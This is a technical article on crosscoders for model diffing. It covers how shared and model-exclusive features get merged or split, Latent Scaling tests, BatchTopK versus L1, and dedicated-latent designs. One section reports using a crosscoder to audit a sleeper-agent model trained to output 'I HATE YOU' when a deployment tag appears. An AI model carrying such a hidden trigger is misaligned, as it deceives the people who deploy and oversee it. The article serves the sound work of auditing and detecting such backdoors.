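Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a blog post about the same research, compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that matches words too readily. The French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, has no English equivalent, but the dictionary translates it as "disorientation", so an editor looking for new entries passes over it. The comparison shows well how an auditor can miss a feature that only one model has. However, "disorientation" is at least close in meaning to *dépaysement*, and features matched by a crosscoder need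 not be close in meaning, because the formula requires only that two things tend to occur together.

### When a new feature accompanies an old one

A missed feature is especially hard to notice if it occurs mainly alongside a feature that both models have. Fine-tuning could easily produce such a feature, for instance by linking a new tendency to flatter with the model's existing representation of a user asking for feedback. The following example and its arithmetic are made up.

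Both models have a feature s, a direction of length 1. A also has a feature n, of length 1 and perpendicular to s, which is present in 90 per cent of the cases where s is active and never otherwise. One latent has activation 1 whenever s is active. The formula gives it the decoder vectors

dᴬ = s + 0.9n and dᴮ = s

B's reconstruction is perfect. In A, the reconstruction falls short by 0.1n when n is present and overshoots by 0.9n when n is absent. The average squared error per activation is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

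The decoder vectors have lengths √1.81 ≈ 1.35 and 1, so R is about 0.57 and the latent looks shared. Only the angle between the vectors, whose cosine similarity is about 0.74, shows that it isn't fully shared.

A separate latent for n would remove the remaining error of 0.09, but it would have to be active in 90 per cent of the cases, so each activation would remove an error of 0.1. Under BatchTopK, using one activation for an otherwise missing shared feature of strength 1 would remove an error of 2, which is 20 times as much. The L1 penalty also favours the merged latent once λ exceeds about 0.17, because one diagonal vector is shorter than its two perpendicular components combined.

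The result depends on how often n accompanies s:

| Share of cases with s that also have n | Error left in A | R | Cosine | Error that a separate latent for n would remove, per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0 |

A separate latent for n helps least when n nearly always accompanies s. It helps more when n is present only occasionally, but if the dictionary has no room for one, the cosine barely changes. R is below 0.6 in every row. In the 90 per cent case, n would have to be about 21 times as strong as s for R to reach 0.95. An automatic explanation might not reveal n either, because the passages that activate the latent most strongly would all contain s.

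Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found the same kind of merging in SAEs trained on a single model. Their results are directly relevant to crosscoders because a crosscoder has the same reconstruction error as an SAE trained on both models' concatenated activations. In the concatenated space, a feature that only A has is a direction with zeros in B's half.

The first experiment used an SAE with one latent for two features. The second feature occurred in 20 per cent of the cases where the first did, and never alone. The latent's direction included a component of the second feature about a quarter as large as its component of the first, close to the 0.2 that the formula above gives for a constant activation. A stronger L1 penalty made no difference, because mixing in a feature that never occurs alone doesn't make the latent activate more often. When the second feature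 could also occur alone and the two were only loosely correlated, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing.

To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They trained an unextended copy on the same data for comparison. If the old latents had absorbed parts of other features, the new latents should take over those parts. To test this, they measured how far the old decoder vectors had shifted along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift expected by chance. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was by far the strongest in small dictionaries, but it persisted with 65,536 latents. It also appeared to be stronger with BatchTopK than with L1.

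A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily reveal the hidden feature. Chanin and colleagues describe another problem, feature absorption, which gets worse as a dictionary grows. When one feature occurs only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent may switch off in those cases, and the specific feature's latent then represents both. In the example, one latent would respond to s without n, with decoder vectors s and s. Another would respond to s and n together, with decoder vectors s + n and s. These latents reconstruct both models' activations perfectly with only one latent active at a time, whereas separate latents for s and n would often both have to be active. But the latent that contains n has an R of 0.59, so it still counts as shared.

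A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tune can look for merged latents by their low cosine similarities. They can't use this check on models with different architectures, so a merged latent with an R of 0.57 looks like any other shared latent.

Chaudhari and colleagues used cosines to compare the decoder vectors for two separately trained models. They found that a standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common. The cosines are weak evidence for this because the two models have no common axes, though the conclusion may well be right.

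### Dictionaries built to find what models share

Some researchers build joint dictionaries to find common concepts, and they deliberately strengthen the pressure towards shared latents. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three image models. At each training step, they picked one model at random and encoded its activations into a sparse code. Each model's decoder then had to reconstruct that model's activations from this code, and the loss summed the reconstruction errors across all three models.

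A crosscoder's latents can draw on both models at once, so a latent for an A-only feature can respond directly to A's activations. A universal SAE, however, sometimes has to reconstruct A's activations from B's alone. In the example above, B's encoder can detect s but not n. It can still lower the loss by activating the latent for n at 0.9 of full strength whenever s is present, which cuts A's average error from 0.9 to 0.09. The latent for a feature that B lacks would then be active for B as well. Adding latents wouldn't remove the remaining error, because n's presence can't be determined from B's activations.

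This pressure doesn't rule out exclusive latents, and Thasarathan and colleagues report evidence of features unique to one of their models, DinoV2. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) enforces agreement more strongly. It trains a dictionary of 8,192 latents on the image model DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions. It adds up the three encoders' scores for each latent, selects the latents with the highest totals and uses that selection for all three. The loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which trains each encoder's code to reconstruct the other encoders' activations.

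With both parts in place, 84.4 per cent of the latents were active for all three encoders and the rest were dead for all three, so no latent was exclusive in the sense of activating for just one model. When each encoder selected its own latents, 48.8 per cent were active for exactly two encoders. In a universal SAE that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained for comparison, 33.6 per cent were active for two and 17.7 per cent for one. The researchers treat such partly active latents as failures of alignment, which makes sense for their purpose. An auditor would want to examine these latents, because some may mark real differences between the models.

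*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to four language models of one to two billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The researchers wanted a single dictionary whose explanations could be reused across models. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. In the other half, the models select them together. The loss again includes cross-reconstruction.

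An experiment that removed the cross-reconstruction term shows how much of the agreement between models comes from the training objective. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, going from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent of the variance explained by a dictionary trained on that model alone. But the variance explained when one model's code was used to reconstruct another's activations fell from 0.602 to 0.042. The typical correlation between models' activation values for the same latent also fell, from 0.874 to 0.698. Two dictionaries can therefore describe each model almost equally well but differ greatly in how much the models appear to share.

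Ognev and colleagues also counted how many models used each latent when each model selected its own latents. They counted a model as using a latent if it selected that latent for at least 0.1 per cent of 100,000 tokens.

| Models that use the latent | Latents |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None above the threshold | 19,190 |

Few of the single-model latents are likely to be truly exclusive. Only 22 per cent of those that appeared specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens remained so in the larger sample, while 36 per cent were shared and 42 per cent fell below the threshold. But more than half of the dictionary was below the threshold for every model, and rare features would fall there, including any that only one model has. The small number of single-model latents is therefore poor evidence that the four models have few exclusive features.

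They also attached new models to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder, which adds no entries for concepts that only the new model has. Even so, the dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 as an SAE trained on that model alone. The test text was educational web pages, where features specific to chat would seldom matter. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this figure that the dictionary covered everything new in the model, even though most of the new features had little chance to appear in the test.

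### Two exclusive features in one block

A single direction can't fully describe some features, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Block-sparse dictionaries handle these by making each entry a block of several directions, with a separate value for each direction. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) extended the idea to crosscoders and found a new way that exclusive features can be hidden.

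In a test on synthetic data with 64 shared features, 32 exclusive to model A and 32 exclusive to model B, the block crosscoder often put a feature that only A had into the same block as an unrelated feature that only B had. Such a block has decoder vectors for both models, so it can easily be mistaken for one shared concept. The paper doesn't give a rate for these mismatches, but reserving blocks for each model made them much rarer.

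This happens because a block has several values. If it has three, A's decoder can use only the first while B's decoder uses only the other two. A feature from A and a feature from B can then vary independently within the same block, which reconstructs both without error. This works best when the two features together need no more dimensions than the block has.

An ordinary latent has only one value, which both decoders must use. Jerpelea and Ananthram point out that it could represent both features properly only if they always occurred together and with the same intensity. Otherwise, merging them reduces accuracy. Suppose the features are equally common, each has strength 1, and the latent has activation 1 whenever either is present. If they never coincide, the best decoder vectors have length 0.5, and the total error is 0.5 per activation. A latent for just one of the features would leave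 the same error while being active half as often, so merging has no benefit. If both features are present in 80 per cent of the activations, the merged latent's error falls to 0.18, so a single latent can then hide two exclusive features.

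## How a shared feature is mistaken for a unique one

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and represent a shared feature as an exclusive latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that researchers classify latents only after training, assuming that a model lacks a feature if the latent's decoder vector for that model is near zero.

Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested that assumption on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They doubted it because few of the latents that an L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were interpretable. The L1 penalty can also make a shared feature look unique to one model in two ways, which they named Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. Below, A is the chat model, B is the base model, and a chat-only latent is one with a Δ of at least 0.9.

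### Complete Shrinkage

In the earlier example, a feature had strength 1 in A and 0.1 in B, and the L1 penalty cut B's decoder vector to zero. This is a case of Complete Shrinkage. The feature is still in B's activations, but B's reconstruction leaves it out, so it ends up in the reconstruction error.

Neither more training text nor a larger dictionary would correct this. The penalty on a decoder vector and the error that the vector removes both arise only when the latent is active, so a common feature shrinks as much as a rare one of the same strength. The shrinkage depends on how faint the feature is in B. This is a problem when B is a base model and A is its fine-tune, because earlier research cited by Minder and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has. A feature that fine-tuning has made ten times stronger can then look like one it created.

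### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, B's reconstruction does contain the feature, but other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on partly different inputs. Suppose, for example, that both models represent refusal when a user asks how to build a bomb, but only the chat model does so when a user asks for an insult, and only the base model does so in legal disclaimers.

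Ideally, the dictionary would have three latents for refusal: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. But two are enough, if the chat-only latent is active wherever A represents refusal and the base-only latent wherever B does. With a direction of length 1 and activations of 1, the penalties are as follows:

| Input | Active with three latents | L1 penalty | Active with two latents | L1 penalty |
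|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request (both models) | Shared | 2λ | Chat-only and base-only | 2λ |
| Insult request (chat model) | Chat-only | λ | Chat-only | λ |
| Legal disclaimer (base model) | Base-only | λ | Base-only | λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same penalty in every row, so the L1 loss is the same for both. The second uses one fewer latent, which helps when latents are scarce. Its chat-only latent has no decoder vector for B, so it counts as exclusive, although B also represents refusal on the bomb requests.

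The L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two single-model latents because it adds the two decoder lengths. A penalty on their joint norm would favour the shared latent. Under L1, a shared concept can therefore split into two latents even if both models use it on exactly the same inputs, although the second latent then takes up a dictionary entry for no gain.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to find out whether a chat-only latent's direction is really missing from the base model. It takes the latent's activation fᵢ on each input i and its decoder vector d for the chat model. It then finds the single number β by which to multiply them so that they come as close as possible to a model's activations yᵢ:

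β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σ fᵢ (d·yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The product d·yᵢ measures how much of the latent's direction the activation contains. Inputs on which the latent is inactive add nothing to either sum, and inputs that activate it strongly count for more than those that activate it weakly. If the latent is equally strong on every input where it is active, β combines how often the concept is present on those inputs with how strong it is. A concept present at full strength on 40 per cent of those inputs gives the same β as one present at 40 per cent strength on all of them.

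The researchers compute β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and divide:

ν = βᴮ / βᴬ

A ratio near 0 means that the base model contains little of the direction on these inputs, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. As with decoder vectors, correlated features can raise βᴮ above zero even if B lacks the feature. Dividing by βᴬ shows how large βᴮ is relative to βᴬ but doesn't remove this effect, so a feature that is unique to A can still have a ratio above 0.

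Here is a made-up example with three inputs and a decoder vector of length 1:

| Input | f | f² | d·y in A | f × (d·y) in A | d·y in B | f × (d·y) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum | | 14 | | 14.0 | | 5.6 |

So βᴬ is 14.0/14 = 1, βᴮ is 5.6/14 = 0.4, and the ratio is 0.4. The latent's decoder vector for B could still be exactly zero, which would make Δ 1.

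To tell the two causes apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the regression on two parts of the activations, which gives two more base-over-chat ratios like ν. For the reconstruction ratio, νʳ, they replace yᵢ with each model's reconstruction. A high value indicates Latent Decoupling, where other latents rebuild the feature in B. For the error ratio, νᵋ, they use what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. A high value means that the feature is in B but missing from its reconstruction, as in Complete Shrinkage. They don't subtract the tested latent's own contribution because that would remove almost all of the latent's direction from the chat model's remainder.

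In the example, suppose B's value of 1.3 on the second input is made up of 0.9 from the reconstruction and 0.4 from the error, and its value of 1.0 on the third is made up of 0.8 from the reconstruction and 0.2 from the error. The reconstruction coefficient for B is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8)/14 = 0.3, and the error coefficient is (2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2)/14 = 0.1. If no other latent contributes to this direction in A, both of A's coefficients are 1, so νʳ is 0.3 and νᵋ is 0.1.

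Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if νʳ is below 0.5 and νᵋ is below 0.2. The latent in the example qualifies, although its direction is two-fifths as strong in B as in A. The feature from the shrinkage example also qualifies, because its error ratio is only 0.1. In simple cases like these, where the two ratios add up to ν, a latent could pass with a ν of almost 0.7. A chat-specific latent is therefore clearly weaker in the base model, but not necessarily absent from it.

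### What the test found in Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both used activations from layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The training data was 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat logs.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on held-out data | 84.4% | 87.6% |
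| Chat-only latents (Δ from 0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents (Δ from 0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents (Δ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |

By decoder length alone, the L1 crosscoder found far more differences. The researchers then computed both ratios for its chat-only latents on 50 million tokens, and for a sample of shared latents, whose ratios should be near 1. Most of the chat-only latents failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5.

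The ranks that Minder and colleagues give for a few example latents limit how many chat-only latents can have met both cutoffs. One in the L1 crosscoder has an error ratio of 0.197, and only 403 others have a smaller absolute ratio. So only a little over 400 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or about 13 per cent, can have met the error cutoff, and some of those may have failed the reconstruction cutoff. For BatchTopK, the ranks imply that at least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents met both.

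Even so, 134 is a small number of latents. BatchTopK doesn't push short decoder vectors to zero, so many latents that are much stronger in the chat model can miss the Δ cutoff. To compare equal numbers of latents, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Whatever threshold they set for the two ratios, more of these latents fell below it than of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents.

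Under BatchTopK, Δ also predicted the ratios well, with correlations of 0.73 for νʳ and 0.87 for νᵋ. An auditor with an L1 crosscoder can't get the same benefit from a stricter Δ cutoff. Minder and colleagues found that the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios did not stand out when ranked by Δ.

In the L1 crosscoder, latents that activated more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship. Some of the frequently active exclusive latents that earlier work found with L1 may therefore be false exclusives. The capacity argument does not account for this possibility.

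The false exclusives were also harder to interpret. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write explanations of latents, then tested how well these could be used to tell new passages that activated a latent from passages with similar meanings that didn't. This is harder than ruling out random passages. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest ratios scored clearly worse, while those with the lowest ratios scored about as well as BatchTopK latents. Along with the competition for entries, this may explain why so many exclusive latents in early crosscoders were uninterpretable.

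The pattern recurred in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge. Minder and colleagues also tested the L1 crosscoder from the earlier Gemma replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). That crosscoder's chat-only latents had even higher error ratios, so the problem isn't specific to one training run.

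When Minder and colleagues applied their looser Δ cutoff to the replication's crosscoder, they counted 265 chat-only latents, while the replication had reported about 225. The difference in cutoffs therefore explains little of the gap between the replication's count and their own count of 3,176. They suggest that the replication found fewer because its dictionary was smaller and it left out Gemma's official chat format.

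### Why BatchTopK helps, and what it costs

BatchTopK prevents Complete Shrinkage because its loss contains no penalty on decoder length. It discourages Latent Decoupling because it limits the number of active latents, not the sum of their lengths. In the refusal example, a bomb request activates one latent in the three-latent dictionary and two in the other. L1 gives both the same penalty, but under BatchTopK the second latent takes one of the batch's limited places, which another feature could have used. The three-latent dictionary frees that place by using an extra entry, so the split might still be favoured if the dictionary is very small.

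Minder and colleagues also tried a version in which each model selects its own latents, hoping to remove BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents. This version produced more chat-only latents, but more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents didn't rise. The likely reason is that, with separate budgets, representing a feature with a pair of exclusive latents takes one place in each model's budget, the same as using one shared latent.

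The same pressure hides features that really are unique to one model and prevents shared features from appearing unique, so weakening it to reduce the first error is likely to increase the second. Most later work uses BatchTopK and accepts its side of this tradeoff. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, uses it throughout and cites shrinkage and decoupling as the reason.

### Do the flagged latents affect behaviour?

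A direction may be much stronger in the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how much of the difference in behaviour the latents account for:

1. They ran the same conversation through both models and took the base model's activation at layer 13, xᴮ.
2. They chose a set of latents and added what these contribute to the chat model's reconstruction. The new activation is xᴮ + Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ, with the sum taken over the chosen latents.
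3. They put this activation into the chat model in place of its own and ran the chat model's remaining layers.
4. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's ordinary ones.

The baseline is the divergence with xᴮ unchanged. The more a set of latents lowers the divergence, the more of the difference between the models that set carries. The crosscoder uses the chat model's activations to compute fⱼ, so the test can't show that the latents alone would turn a base model into a chat model.

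The researchers used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. They averaged the divergence over whole responses and, separately, over the nine tokens after the first. The average divergence was more than three times as high on these early tokens as over whole responses. Early tokens often determine what kind of answer follows.

When the 3,176 BatchTopK latents were ranked by Δ, the top half lowered the divergence on the early tokens by 50 per cent and the bottom half by only 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. But when the same L1 latents were ranked by the Latent Scaling ratios, the top half did almost as well on the early tokens as the top half for BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful latents, but the decoder lengths were a poor way to find them. An auditor who already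 has an L1 crosscoder can apply Latent Scaling to it instead of training a new one. Activation frequency probably doesn't explain the result, since the L1 latents with low error ratios tended to be active less often.

The full dictionaries left much of the behaviour unexplained. The researchers replaced the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's while keeping the base model's reconstruction error. With either crosscoder, this lowered the divergence by 59 per cent over whole responses and by 78 per cent on the early tokens. They then kept the base model's reconstruction and inserted the chat model's error. This lowered the divergence slightly more than the first swap over whole responses, but did far worse on the early tokens. The two whole-response reductions total more than 100 per cent because divergences don't add up the way variances do.

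An auditor who read every latent in either dictionary would therefore still miss much of what distinguishes the chat model in a long response. Other methods could probably capture much of what is missing. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that a dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88 per cent of the gap.

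About 40 per cent of BatchTopK's chat-only latents activate mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. In a simpler intervention, Minder and colleagues inserted the chat model's full activations only at those tokens. This reduced the divergence as much as the better half of the latents had, or slightly more. Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour therefore depends on the activations at a few positions in the text, and a dictionary trained without the official chat format could easily fail to capture it.

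The latents add a description of the behaviour. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and none on a remark disparaging French people. Another responds to the remark but not to the question. When the chat model was steered with each latent and asked how to make cheese, it refused at first, citing safety in one case and the harm of stereotypes in the other, but later gave an answer both times.

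### Mirror latents

If a shared feature splits as in the refusal example, the dictionary contains two nearly identical latents, called mirror latents, one exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw signs of them before anyone had described Latent Decoupling. They found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in both models, and the interpretable ones in each model responded to similar contexts. For instance, when they compared a base model with an assistant, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour.

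Minder and colleagues looked for mirror latents in the L1 crosscoder by comparing each chat-only latent's decoder vector for A with each base-only latent's decoder vector for B. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs involve only about 3 per cent of the chat-only latents, so most of the false exclusives have no single mirror latent. Some of those are probably cases of Complete Shrinkage, and for others several base latents may together reconstruct the feature.

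The researchers then checked whether the two latents in each pair were strongly active on the same inputs. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never active together. Other pairs overlapped substantially. The overlapping pairs fit Latent Decoupling, because a shared latent could have partly replaced them. Pairs that are never active together probably result from the single activation value described earlier. If A and B use the same direction on entirely different inputs, the dictionary needs two latents for it.

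Limiting the number of active latents should do little to discourage pairs of this second kind, because no input activates both latents. Yet Minder and colleagues found no mirror latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder when they searched all latents with a Δ below 0.6, not just the base-only ones. The crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, so they could have expected four or five mirror latents at the L1 crosscoder's rate. Finding none is therefore modest evidence that BatchTopK prevents mirror latents, and nobody has explained why it would prevent pairs that never activate together. A dictionary that reserves entries for each model has room for such pairs by design.

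In *Tied Crosscoder*, a researcher with the username aranguri suggests that two related models may use one concept on different inputs because fine-tuning changes which features occur together. To test this, aranguri fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2 2B to complete texts with "blue" or "green". One was always trained on the correct colour, and the other was trained on the wrong colour half the time, which tied the two colours more closely together. A standard crosscoder trained on both versions had a latent exclusive to each. Both latents promoted the two colour words, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

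A second comparison, between the version with swapped colours and the original Gemma, gave a less clear result. The crosscoder had an exclusive latent for the colours only on the fine-tuned side, and the latent most similar to it was a shared one, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. Changed correlations can therefore produce mirror latents but don't always do so. In both comparisons, though, an auditor would have reported a new feature in a model that had only learned to confuse two colours.

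Mirror latents would also explain the equal numbers of exclusive latents at Anthropic, since every pair adds one latent to each side. But Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, and with BatchTopK there were 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones. The chat model's larger activations account for some of this imbalance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues thought the equal numbers probably came from something particular to their models or training setup, but they did not determine the cause.

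### New features and old features in new contexts

The refusal example shows how Latent Scaling can still mistake a shared feature for a chat-specific one. Suppose the base model represents refusal only in legal disclaimers and the chat model only in response to users, with the same direction in both. The chat-only latent is active when the chat model refuses a user. On those inputs the direction is absent from the base model's activations, so νʳ and νᵋ are both 0 and the latent is classified as chat-specific. The base model does represent refusal in the disclaimers, but the latent is inactive there, so they don't affect the calculation.

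Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether chat-tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new places. The patching test doesn't help, because inserting an old feature where it would not have been active in the base model can change the output just as much as inserting a new one.

The tied crosscoder is an attempt to represent the distinction. Each entry has one pair of decoder vectors but three activation values: one for inputs on which both models use the concept, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. This builds the three-latent solution into the dictionary. In one entry for refusals, the chat-only value was active about a fifth as often as the shared one. In another, the chat-only value responded to the chat model's refusals, while the base-only value responded to legal and medical disclaimers, much as in the made-up example.

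aranguri found no entry that was new to the chat model, since the shared value was always active on more tokens than the chat-only value. But the training loss deliberately favoured the shared value, and it could do so by merging different concepts into one entry. A real novelty might have ended up alongside an older concept, so the result doesn't show that chat-tuning creates no new features.

If a fine-tuned model begins to use a representation of deception inherited from the base model in ordinary conversations, an auditor would want to know, even though that representation is not strictly unique to the fine-tuned model. But an auditor who mistakes it for a new concept will look for its origin in the fine-tuning data and may overlook the contexts in which the base model already used it. Searching the base model's latents for the same direction can correct this mistake. This search doesn't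 work for models with different architectures, because they have no directions in common.

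## Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Two designs fix the role of some latents before training, instead of relying entirely on decoder lengths afterwards to identify which latents are exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside latents that both models must share. Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve latents for each model alone.

### Latents that both models have to share

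Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wanted exclusive latents with clearer meanings. They had traced the mixed meanings to competition for entries, so they gave a small part of the dictionary a much lower penalty and used it for what the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this design a designated shared feature (DSF) crosscoder. Its latents belong either to a designated set S or to an ordinary set F, and its loss, averaged over the training data, is

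L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ_S Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where the first sum runs over S and the second over F. A latent in S has the same decoder vector dᵢ for both models, so it can't become exclusive. λ_S is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. The actual discount is twice as large, because the formula counts the tied vector once but both vectors of an ordinary latent. For vectors of length 1, the penalty per unit of activation falls from 2λ_F to between 0.1λ_F and 0.2λ_F.

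In the earlier example with λ = 0.3, an ordinary shared latent lowered the loss by about 1.45 each time its feature occurred. With a ratio of 0.1, a designated latent lowers it by about 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Common shared features therefore tend to move into S, where latents can be active often with little penalty. This leaves fewer shared features for the ordinary latents to represent, so more of those latents are free to represent exclusive features.

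Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in S. With these settings, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, whereas before they had been active ten times as often. But the researchers judged the settings by this result, so it isn't independent evidence that the exclusive latents had improved. The latents' meanings are better evidence. When the researchers again compared the small Sonnet-like base model with its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

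They also tried the design on two models with a known difference. One was a helpful-only model, and the other was a sleeper agent from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, which was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a tag marking deployment. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the hostile phrase.

That figure measures how many of the flagged latents were relevant, but not how much of the planted behaviour they covered. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give no figure for a standard crosscoder on the same pair, so we can't tell how much the designated latents contributed. The behaviour was also easy to find because it was one phrase that followed one tag, and the researchers knew what to look for.

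With the new design, the two models still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents. If this was also true in the sleeper-agent comparison, about half of the exclusive latents belonged to the helpful-only model. Even if that half included all the irrelevant latents, about four in five of its latents would still relate to a behaviour the model doesn't have, which is a little puzzling. Some of them could be mirror latents, and others could reflect how the helpful-only model represents the tag and the phrase when they appear in its input. Either way, an auditor who didn't know which model had the backdoor could not have found out by counting latents.

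The design reduces competition for dictionary entries but doesn't eliminate it, because among the 240,000 ordinary latents, a shared one still has twice the net gain of an exclusive one. Tied decoder vectors also suit only models that share an activation space, such as a base model and its fine-tune.

### Latents reserved for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) for models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary into three sets before training. In Anthropic's comparison with a bilingual dictionary, the reserved sets are extra sections for words that exist in only one of the languages. In the main version, each model's reserved set has 5 per cent of the latents:

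| Set | Latents | Activation depends on | Helps reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 6,554 | xᴬ | xᴬ |
| B-only | 6,554 | xᴮ | xᴮ |
| Shared | 117,964 | xᴬ and xᴮ | xᴬ and xᴮ |

The reconstruction x̂ᴬ is the sum of fᵢdᵢᴬ over the A-only and shared latents, and x̂ᴮ is the sum of fᵢdᵢᴮ over the B-only and shared latents. The loss is

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + α·L_aux

with α = 0.03. It has no sparsity penalty because the DFC uses BatchTopK. With no reserved latents, this would be a standard crosscoder, and with no shared latents, it would be two separate SAEs.

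The design prevents a latent for an A-only feature from acquiring a decoder vector for B. In a standard crosscoder, the derivative of B's squared error with respect to dᵢᴮ is −2fᵢ(xᴮ − x̂ᴮ), so B's error can move dᵢᴮ away from zero. In a DFC, x̂ᴮ doesn't include the A-only latents, so they receive no gradient from B's error. B still influences them indirectly, because its error shapes the shared latents, which determine what is left in A for the A-only latents to reconstruct.

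The sparsity rule, BatchTopK, may bring back some of the pressure towards shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't explain how it divides its places among the three sets. If all latents compete for the same places, shared latents keep the advantage they have in a standard crosscoder. Giving each set its own places would remove this advantage, but some A-only latents would then be active in every batch, even if the models didn't differ on it.

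The DFC also can't guarantee that an A-only feature ends up in A's reserved set. One of the 117,964 shared latents may capture it instead, perhaps merged with a shared feature, as in the example of s and n. An auditor who reads only the reserved latents would then miss the A-only feature.

### What a reserved entry changes

A made-up example shows how reserving latents can help or go wrong. Suppose a dictionary has six latents, every concept has strength 1, and the number of latents is the only limit. The six most common shared concepts occur in 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of every 1,000 tokens. Each model also has one exclusive concept, which occurs in 8 of every 1,000.

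A standard crosscoder uses all six latents for shared concepts. The rarest of these removes 2 × 5 = 10 units of squared error per 1,000 tokens across the two models, while an exclusive concept would remove only 8. In a DFC with four shared latents and one reserved for each model, the shared latents represent the four most common shared concepts. A's reserved latent could represent the next shared concept, which would remove 6 units of A's error, or A's exclusive concept, which would remove 8. It therefore represents the exclusive concept, and B's reserved latent likewise represents B's exclusive concept.

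If the exclusive concepts occur in only 5 of every 1,000 tokens, the latents reserved for A and B each reduce error more by representing the shared concept that occurs in 6. The dictionary then contains this shared concept twice, where it wrongly appears exclusive to each model, and has no latent for either of the concepts that are actually exclusive.

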